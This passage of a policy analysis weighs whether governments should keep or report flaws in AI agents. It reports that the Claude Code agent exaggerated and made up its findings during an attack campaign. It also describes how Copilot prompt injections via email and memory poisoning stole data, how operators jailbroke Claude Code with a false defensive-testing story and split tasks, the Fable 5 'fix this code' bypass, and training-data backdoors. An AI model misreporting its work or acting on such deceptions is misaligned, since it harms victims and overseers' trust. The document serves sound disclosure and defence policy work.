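| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | July–August 2026 | September–November 2026 | Use Copilot normally |

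*Trust No AI* (2024) describes the 2024 flaw. That attack also began with an email and searched the user's inbox, but the theft succeeded only if the user clicked. CoSnitch also let an attacker write instructions into Copilot's memory, where they survived a change of password or device. That would be useful to a spy, because most stolen access ends when the victim changes the password. The security firm Varonis found CoSnitch partly by questioning Copilot about itself, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The dates come from the United Nations University.

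Varonis found other vulnerabilities in Copilot. In January 2026, Microsoft fixed one that let an attack start with a single click and continue after the user closed the chat. In June, it patched SearchLeak, which could expose emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

ReLeak is the most telling case because it came from the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of the security firm Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click ways to steal data through an email. All three started the same way as EchoLeak, and Microsoft's defences against hidden instructions stopped none of them. Copilot could now display more images, create documents and run code, and the researchers used each of these new abilities to get data out, according to *An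 Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". It knew of no customers who had been attacked.

Microsoft got somewhat faster. It repaired the ReLeak flaw in Copilot's code-running tool within about seven weeks, and the other two flaws within about three and a half months. Each repair closed one route for getting data out but left the underlying weakness in place. If Copilot keeps gaining abilities, it will probably have more such routes.

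These dates also show that agent exploits can last longer than the assumed two weeks, though that may be a fair guess for a single wording that a developer can block with a filter. EchoLeak lasted about four months after Microsoft learned of it, and would presumably have lasted longer if Aim had not reported it. At the earlier example's 100,000 dollars a month, four months of access are worth 400,000 dollars, far more than the developers' top rewards.

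The case for keeping such a flaw is weaker than its lifespan alone suggests. Outside researchers found at least eight data-leaking flaws in Copilot products between early 2024 and August 2026, counting the three ReLeak flaws separately. These were different flaws, so the count doesn't give a rediscovery rate, but it shows that several capable teams were searching the same product for the same kind of weakness. An agency holding a flaw like EchoLeak would have had to assume that one of those teams might find it in any given month. The agency could also expect to find a replacement, so it would lose less if someone else found the flaw or if it disclosed the flaw itself.

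### The Claude Code campaign

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It reads and writes code, runs commands and can use other tools the user connects. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected accounts using it to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The operation targeted about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

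Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself, and gave them to separate copies of the agent. This jailbreak depended more on a plausible story than on clever wording. Real security testers make many of the same requests, so a developer that blocked them all would lose honest customers.

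The agent then surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It used mostly standard open-source tools. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The humans chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from survey to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one example, the agent worked for between one and four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

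The agent frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators' claim to be doing defensive testing worked for long enough to get the operation started, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking. Anthropic didn't give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the operators worked undetected.

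### Critics' doubts

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other defenders can use to look for the same intruder. It also did not name the targets or explain why it thought the group was Chinese. Without that evidence, nobody outside the company could test the attribution or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

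Others doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, wondered why the attackers could get what they wanted from a model that so often frustrated everyone else. The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers had not invented anything new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected Anthropic of scaring the public to get openly available models regulated. Anthropic also had to correct its first announcement, which said the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They made thousands of requests, often several per second.

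The criticism of the attribution is fair. A company that sees only its own product's records can describe what an account did more reliably than it can identify who was behind it. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because it measures work rather than decisions. A person can choose a ministry as the target in a minute, and that choice matters more than an hour of scanning.

The doubts about whether an agent could do such work now look weak. Just over a year later, OpenAI's agents wrote 948 working Linux exploits in a single run. LeCun's suspicion of motive is harder to assess. A safety-minded developer benefits from a frightening story, but Anthropic volunteered that its own product had helped break into government agencies, and it included the agent's embarrassing errors. The campaign seems most likely to have happened much as Anthropic described, but outsiders should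 be less confident about its link to the Chinese state.

### Which method would a service want to keep?

A flaw like EchoLeak is useful only against targets that use Copilot, but it could let an intelligence agency search a target's whole mailbox through an assistant that already has permission to read it, which would be hard to do any other way. An agency that wants to spy on a foreign ministry that uses Copilot therefore has a strong motive to keep the flaw secret, though the motive is weaker if its own ministers use Copilot too.

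The story that misled Claude Code instead gives an intelligence service labour, which Anthropic compares to that of a team of experienced hackers. As with other jailbreaks, this is worth a lot to a state without strong models of its own but little to one that has them.

In the rule derived from EternalBlue, v is therefore close to zero for a state with good AI of its own. The harm H falls on third parties anywhere in the world, including that state's own companies. D is also small, because telling a developer about a false story gives attackers no patch to study. Such a state should report the method even if better classifiers remove only a modest share of later harm. A state that lacks the capability and doesn't count foreign victims will reach the opposite conclusion, and no American or British review can change that.

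Reporting the two methods also has different effects. Microsoft could protect every customer at once by closing the routes through which EchoLeak sent out data. Anthropic could ban the accounts and watch for the same pattern, but the operators could open new accounts and invent a new cover story. Malpedia, a malware index run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists 37 group designations under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Some of these may not be states, but the number suggests that bans did not deter people.

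### What the developer's logs reveal

An intelligence service that attacks a hosted agent or uses one as a tool leaves evidence with the developer, but the victim of a prompt injection may see almost none of it. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the victim's browser or company network records. An attack using the Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in January 2026 got past the security software on company computers, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the malicious links in SearchLeak pointed to genuine Microsoft addresses, so ordinary filters were less likely to block them.

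The developer sees far more. With EchoLeak, the attacker's email, Copilot's search, its answer and the outgoing data all passed through Microsoft's systems. As with the invented office agent, a developer that learns of the method can search its records for earlier uses, if its privacy promises to customers allow it. Rediscovery can therefore expose an intelligence service's past operations as well as cut off its future access.

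Using an agent as a weapon is riskier still for the service. An organisation that suffers a conventional hack sees only the part of the operation that touched its own network, although it might learn to copy the tool used against it, as Symantec believed happened with Buckeye and an NSA tool. When attackers ran an operation through Claude Code, Anthropic, an American company, could see the whole campaign, including the instructions, the targets, the progress against each of them and the documentation that the agent wrote at every stage. Anthropic used the same records to warn the victims.

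It is surprising, then, that a state would take this risk. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* suggests that the state may have been testing pieces of autonomous hacking despite the chance of exposure. The operators may also have expected detection to be slow, or valued the agent enough to accept losing some accounts. They used mostly standard tools, so exposure revealed little secret software.

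A more careful intelligence service can avoid developers' logs by running a downloadable model on its own machines. It gives up some capability and has to supply the hardware, but no developer can watch or ban it. As these models improve, logs will help developers catch fewer of the most capable services, and mostly those in a hurry. Logs also do little to expose a short operation that looks like normal work. Developers publish only cases they caught, so we can't use those cases to work out what share they miss.

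Governments have their own interest in these records. If Anthropic or Microsoft notices a foreign intelligence service at work, an American agency might prefer that the company keep watching rather than ban the accounts immediately, because the operators' instructions are useful intelligence. But the victims remain exposed while the company watches. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them during its investigation, which was probably the better choice, since some of the targets had already been breached.

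### Governments' agents as targets

Governments that collect agent exploits are also adopting AI themselves. In late 2024 some 20,000 British civil servants took part in a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from 269 million dollars in August 2022 to 4.3 billion a year later, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. These figures show how quickly a department can become dependent on AI, but not how many agents governments run, because they cover all kinds of AI and the contracts are from before agents were common.

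The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt opponents. A foreign intelligence service that can mislead a defensive agent gains the agent's access to the network and might also cause it to overlook an intruder.

Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about attacks that happen before a government installs the model. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models did not need more poisoned documents, although they learned from far more text. The backdoor in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much bigger than those tested, so the results don't prove that a state could use a ministry's assistant to spy on it. They do weaken the idea that an attacker must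 control a large share of a model's training data. A department that tests only for known prompt injections would not find such a backdoor, because it wouldn't know the trigger.

Agents built for attack, unlike human hackers, can be hijacked through the text they read. An attacking agent has to read files, messages and error reports on the network it has entered, and the network's owner controls what they contain. Hidden instructions in a decoy file might send the agent after worthless data or get it to reveal what its operators want. Just Security warns that other states may take a keen interest in sabotaging autonomous hacking agents and that operators could lose control of them. If a government runs such agents and keeps a prompt injection secret for use against a rival, the rival could use the same method against the government's agents. Disclosing it to the developer might protect those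 agents as much as the public's.

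## Claude Fable 5: a government acts on a reported jailbreak

A government that learns of a flaw in an AI agent can also force the product off the market. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls so broad that Anthropic suspended access for all users. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak of the model. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier.

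### From release to suspension

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to withhold the hacking abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours on testing before the release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The government knew the release date and did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

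Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the suspension, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

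In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed what happened after the release. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

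On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. At 5.21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

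Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export control law. One expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

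### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, probably because the government could choose who used it, whereas with Fable 5 officials had to trust the safeguards.

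The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### What was Anthropic told, and did it refuse to act?

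The table lists each party's position. Much of the information comes from unnamed sources, but Anthropic published statements and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave his account on the record.

| Question | Anthropic's side | The administration's side | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence did the government give Anthropic? | A spoken description only; no details in the first call or the letter | A trusted partner had proved the jailbreak, and officials raised it with the company | Does not discuss its talks with governments |
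| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No; it never refused to fix anything | Yes; it declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | No public comment |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Narrow, and other models could do the same | It opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos | No public position |

The two accounts of the evidence conflict less than they appear to. Amazon had told Anthropic about the technique before telling the government. But in its 12 June statement, Anthropic referred to a report that it *believed* was the basis for the order, so officials had apparently not confirmed which finding worried them. Without that confirmation, a developer can't be sure it is fixing the right flaw.

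In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he declined to do either. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Amodei probably did refuse to withdraw the model voluntarily, because Anthropic's own source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, and Fable 5 was still online that evening. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so on that Friday the company could only withdraw the model or leave it running.

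The two sides also disagree about the hours before that deadline. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic, while the source close to Anthropic described a demand at 1 p.m. with no explanation. An official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. The source said there was no retreat and that Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

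Amazon could settle some of this but has said almost nothing. It had invested at least 13 billion dollars in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. But the government acted only against Anthropic. An official told Axios this was because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

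The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak aimed at Fable's extra safeguards, and would fit the concern in the letter about foreign military intelligence. Senator Mark Warner, whose bill would define AI security vulnerabilities, suspected hostility toward Anthropic and told CyberScoop there were "serious questions" about the motive. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the earlier disputes.

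### What "fix this code" unlocked

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft strategist who runs the firm Luta Security. The firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and another Claude model, Opus, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

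Moussouris did not regard this as a jailbreak. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to know where it is, and a script that checks the repair has to try the attack. A model that cannot help with either is much less useful for defence. But an attacker can use the same answers to learn where to look in unpatched software.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic lists could do the same, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

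The administration's strongest argument starts from Anthropic's own statement that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. Only safeguards separated the public from the model. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 may pose the same risk that kept Mythos off the market. An official who heard that a request as ordinary as "fix this code" had worked could reasonably wonder which other requests would get past the safeguards.

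The published evidence supports Anthropic on what Amazon demonstrated, but it shows much less about what the technique could have done with harder code. Some of the flaws were already public, which makes finding them a weak test of the model's ability, since it may have read about them in training. Amazon's researchers had planted the others. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models on easy flaws can't show whether "fix this code" would have revealed a deep flaw that no other model could find. Without a test on such a flaw, officials couldn't establish that the jailbreak opened all of Mythos, and Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

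### The repair and its cost

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block clearly harmful requests, such as writing ransomware, and risky ones that professionals also make, such as writing an exploit. Anthropic also wants them to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It believes Amazon's technique got only requests within that margin past the classifiers.

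The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If one attempt in 100 gets through and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 100 tries for each success, and that many blocked requests may draw attention to the account. The 99 per cent figure covers only this technique. The Commerce Department had imposed the controls. Researchers from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

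When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The block therefore barely hinders an attacker working on the code in Amazon's report. The new classifier protects people only if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 misses.

Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has given no figure. Even a small increase could matter because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose that Fable 5 gets ten million coding requests a day, that 100 of them use Amazon's technique, and that the new classifier blocks an extra one in every 200 harmless requests. It would stop 99 attempts and interrupt about 50,000 harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but they show why Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back,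 But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* calls the new safeguards "friendly fire". Moussouris argues there that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and will have to defend themselves with the weaker model.

Fable 5 was also a strange model to single out for weak safeguards. In July the research group FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than 300 dollars each, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI published these results after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5, so the June version may have been less robust. The results still show that a government worried about jailbreaks had more vulnerable models to consider, though such a model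 is less dangerous if it is also worse at hacking.

### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Two proposals appeared within weeks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, came out on 26 June and suggests that the government judge each jailbreak on four axes:

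- universality: whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields
- depth: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that an agent carries out
- unlocks: how dangerous the released information or behaviour is, compared with what people can already get
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and match the response to the severity. Responses would range from a patch to identity checks on users and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. The government could also help protect likely targets. Under this procedure, officials would have compared Fable 5 with the weaker models before deciding whether to restrict it.

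In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Glasswing partners, which also has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. Reviewers add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. They can then raise the level, for example if no quick repair exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

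Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0.

To see how the schemes differ, suppose a government laboratory invents a two-paragraph cover story that gets a hosted coding agent to find deep flaws in almost any program and write exploits for them. No other available model can find these flaws. Only the laboratory knows the story, which works by the second attempt and keeps working through an hours-long task. It does not unlock help with biology or chemistry.

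| Feature of the invented jailbreak | CNAS | CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Works on almost any program, but only in hacking | Universality: middle | Breadth: high |
| Keeps working through a long task | Depth: highest | No separate axis |
| Produces exploits that no other available model can | Unlocks: high | Capability gain: at or near the maximum of 4 |
| Works by the second attempt | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization: high |
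| Only the laboratory knows it | Diffusion: lowest | Discoverability: 0, if secrecy is what counts |

This would count as a serious jailbreak under both schemes. CNAS does not combine its ratings into a single number, so officials would have to weigh the highest rating for depth against the lowest for diffusion. On the CJS scale, three high scores should put the total toward the upper end, and reviewers could raise it further if Anthropic had no quick fix.

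The last row matters most for retention, because an agency that keeps a jailbreak secret could cite that secrecy as a reason to rate it less severe. But a cover story that works by the second attempt may be easy for others to think of, and the CJS draft gives a high score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public. An equities board should therefore consider how hard the technique would be to rediscover as well as how many people know it now.

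The CJS draft also favours its author. If weaker models can do everything that Amazon's technique achieved, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline is rated merely informational. That may be right, but it depends on whether reviewers score what the researchers produced or the most that the technique could produce. It would be better to require a test on hard, unpublished flaws before anyone scores the gain as zero.

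Neither scheme appears to have become official policy. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble parts of the CJS draft, so developers seem to be converging on similar questions. But a common score will not end disagreements about severity, as the different ratings for EchoLeak show.

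### Restricting the product as a third choice

The case suggests that a state may struggle to keep a jailbreak of a hosted model working for years. Anthropic trained and deployed a repair within 18 days. At the earlier example's 100,000 dollars a month, 18 days of access are worth about 60,000 dollars, compared with 400,000 for the four months that Microsoft took to repair EchoLeak. Few developers will work this fast unless a government is keeping their best product offline. But Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which makes repeated use of a secret jailbreak risky. A jailbreak can also lose its value without a repair, when freely available models gain the capabilities it unlocks.

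Other jailbreaks remain possible. Anthropic said when it released Fable 5 that making a model fully robust was probably impossible. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute took hours to find a jailbreak that worked for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to agents' longer tasks. The institute has also developed an automated method that refines an attack on a closed model using only information about which versions the model blocks. A state with such skills could probably replace a jailbreak that it reported.

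The government can also restrict access to the product, an option that the American equities review does not consider. In the rule derived from EternalBlue, D is the harm from attackers who exploit a flaw between its disclosure and its repair. If the product is offline during that time, nobody can attack through it and D falls to almost nothing, but honest users lose the product too. A suspension therefore makes sense only if the harm it is likely to prevent each day exceeds what users lose each day. Harm that attackers could cause just as easily with another model doesn't count as prevented.

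Suppose 200 million people each lose ten cents of value a day by using a weaker model. That is 20 million dollars a day, or 360 million over 18 days. To justify that loss, the jailbreak would have to carry a 3.6 per cent chance of causing another 10-billion-dollar attack on the scale of NotPetya during those 18 days. If Anthropic is right that several other models could do the same things, the chance was close to zero. If the technique gave access to everything Mythos can do, 3.6 per cent might be plausible. The calculation leaves out the harm to defenders, who also lost the use of Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

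When a government restricts a model, the developer still needs the details of the jailbreak to fix it. Anthropic got them from Amazon. If the NSA had found the jailbreak itself and the government had sent the same uninformative letter to protect its methods, Anthropic might have spent weeks guessing what the jailbreak was. The public also learns from a suspension that a jailbreak exists. Within days of this suspension, security experts were discussing the phrase "fix this code", which would have been a useful hint to attackers if the model had still been online.

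A state could also restrict a product and keep using it. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA uses Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, and federal agencies were among the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back. An agency usually claims NOBUS because an exploit is too difficult for others. Export controls could give it a similar advantage by law, because its rivals would lose a tool that it keeps. But these controls reach only developers under American jurisdiction, so they don't affect foreign models or copies that people have already downloaded. They also make allies nervous. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own AI.

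The decision also took far less time than an equities review would have. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter, while the VEP gives agencies five business days just to state an interest in a flaw. A real emergency may require such speed, but the government could have run the reported prompts on GPT-5.5 in a few more hours. After seeing what followed Amazon's call, a company that finds a jailbreak in a supplier's model may hesitate to tell the government for fear of losing access to the model, while the supplier's competitors may be eager to report one.

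## Where states report flaws in AI: the British institute and the American clearinghouse

Anthropic complained that officials had given it no details of the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, had been passing it details of such flaws since at least 2025. Both attack AI models with the developers' permission and tell them what worked. Since July 2026 the United States has also had a clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, but it probably doesn't cover jailbreaks.

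### What the testing institutes do with a flaw

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more companies joined them in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, CAISI's task is to work with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

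Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British testers tools and details about their safeguards that outsiders don't see, so the testers can find flaws that an ordinary attacker might miss for a long time. An intelligence agency would especially like to keep such flaws secret, because nobody else is likely to find them soon.

One of CAISI's targets was ChatGPT's agent. According to OpenAI, CAISI combined ordinary software bugs with weaknesses in the AI to build an exploit that worked about half the time, and used the agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, partly because finding the right teams took time. A government tester with a standing agreement presumably knows whom to contact. The repair may also have been easier, since an exploit that chains several flaws fails when the developer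 fixes any one of them.

Jailbreaks are harder to get rid of. Anthropic says the institutes found universal jailbreaks of its safeguards, and that it used the findings to improve its filters. But in December 2025 the British institute reported that it could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that protection varied between companies (UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025)). Its testers had once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* notes that the time had risen. Private disclosure probably contributed to the increase, although developers also had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

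The institute's public report described trends across companies. The accounts of individual flaws came from the developers, who described types of attack and left out the working prompts. Omitting the prompts keeps attackers from copying the methods, but relying on developers for these accounts lets them choose which flaws to make public. A company gets good publicity from a flaw it repaired in one day and has much less reason to write about one that stayed open for six months.

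Neither institute is fully separate from the agencies that might want to use a flaw. The AI Security Institute lists the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the "national security community" among its partners. There is no public evidence that a flaw found in the institute's testing has been used in an intelligence operation. The institute has good reason to prevent such use, because developers could stop cooperating.

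In the United States, the NSA has a role in early testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality terms and limits on how the government uses its access, but it doesn't require agencies to report the flaws they find during that time. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer could refuse access unless the agencies promise to report every flaw. Senator Warner's bill would remove this leverage by making access compulsory, so Congress would need to write a requirement to report every flaw into the law.

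### The British proposal for safeguard bypasses

The institutes' testers can't try everything that millions of users will try after release. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC considered how far the methods for handling software flaws could work for AI safeguards. They proposed that developers set up safeguard bypass disclosure programmes, which take reports from outsiders, and safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which also pay for those reports.

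A bypass is any method that gets past a safeguard. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the NCSC's examples, which include jailbreaks, agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection. Using the term "bypass" avoids the argument over whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. That argument makes it uncertain whether the American equities review covers jailbreaks. A developer should want to know about a failed safeguard whether or not the failure legally counts as a vulnerability.

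The suggested principles draw on the NCSC's research, the institute's tests of safeguards and its experience as a judge of the Gray Swan contest, according to Professional Security. The two bodies also warn that a developer that hasn't laid the groundwork may mishandle the reports it gets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* says the two bodies hope disclosure programmes will keep safeguards effective after a model is in use, much as disclosure does for ordinary software.

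Such programmes could involve a lot of work, since no company could investigate the Gray Swan contest's 60,000 successful attacks one by one. A programme would have to group reports by the weakness involved and deal with the dangerous ones first. The proposal is only advice to developers, and it doesn't oblige GCHQ to report the bypasses its own staff discover.

### How Gold Eagle works

Section 2(d) of the June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", and the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. AI companies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. They search with models including Anthropic's Mythos, and coordinate so that they don't all scan the same program.

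Reports enter through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has received reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes among the affected vendors since 1988. Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and helps check whether each flaw is real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse also helps distribute patches, but it can't order a company to write or install one.

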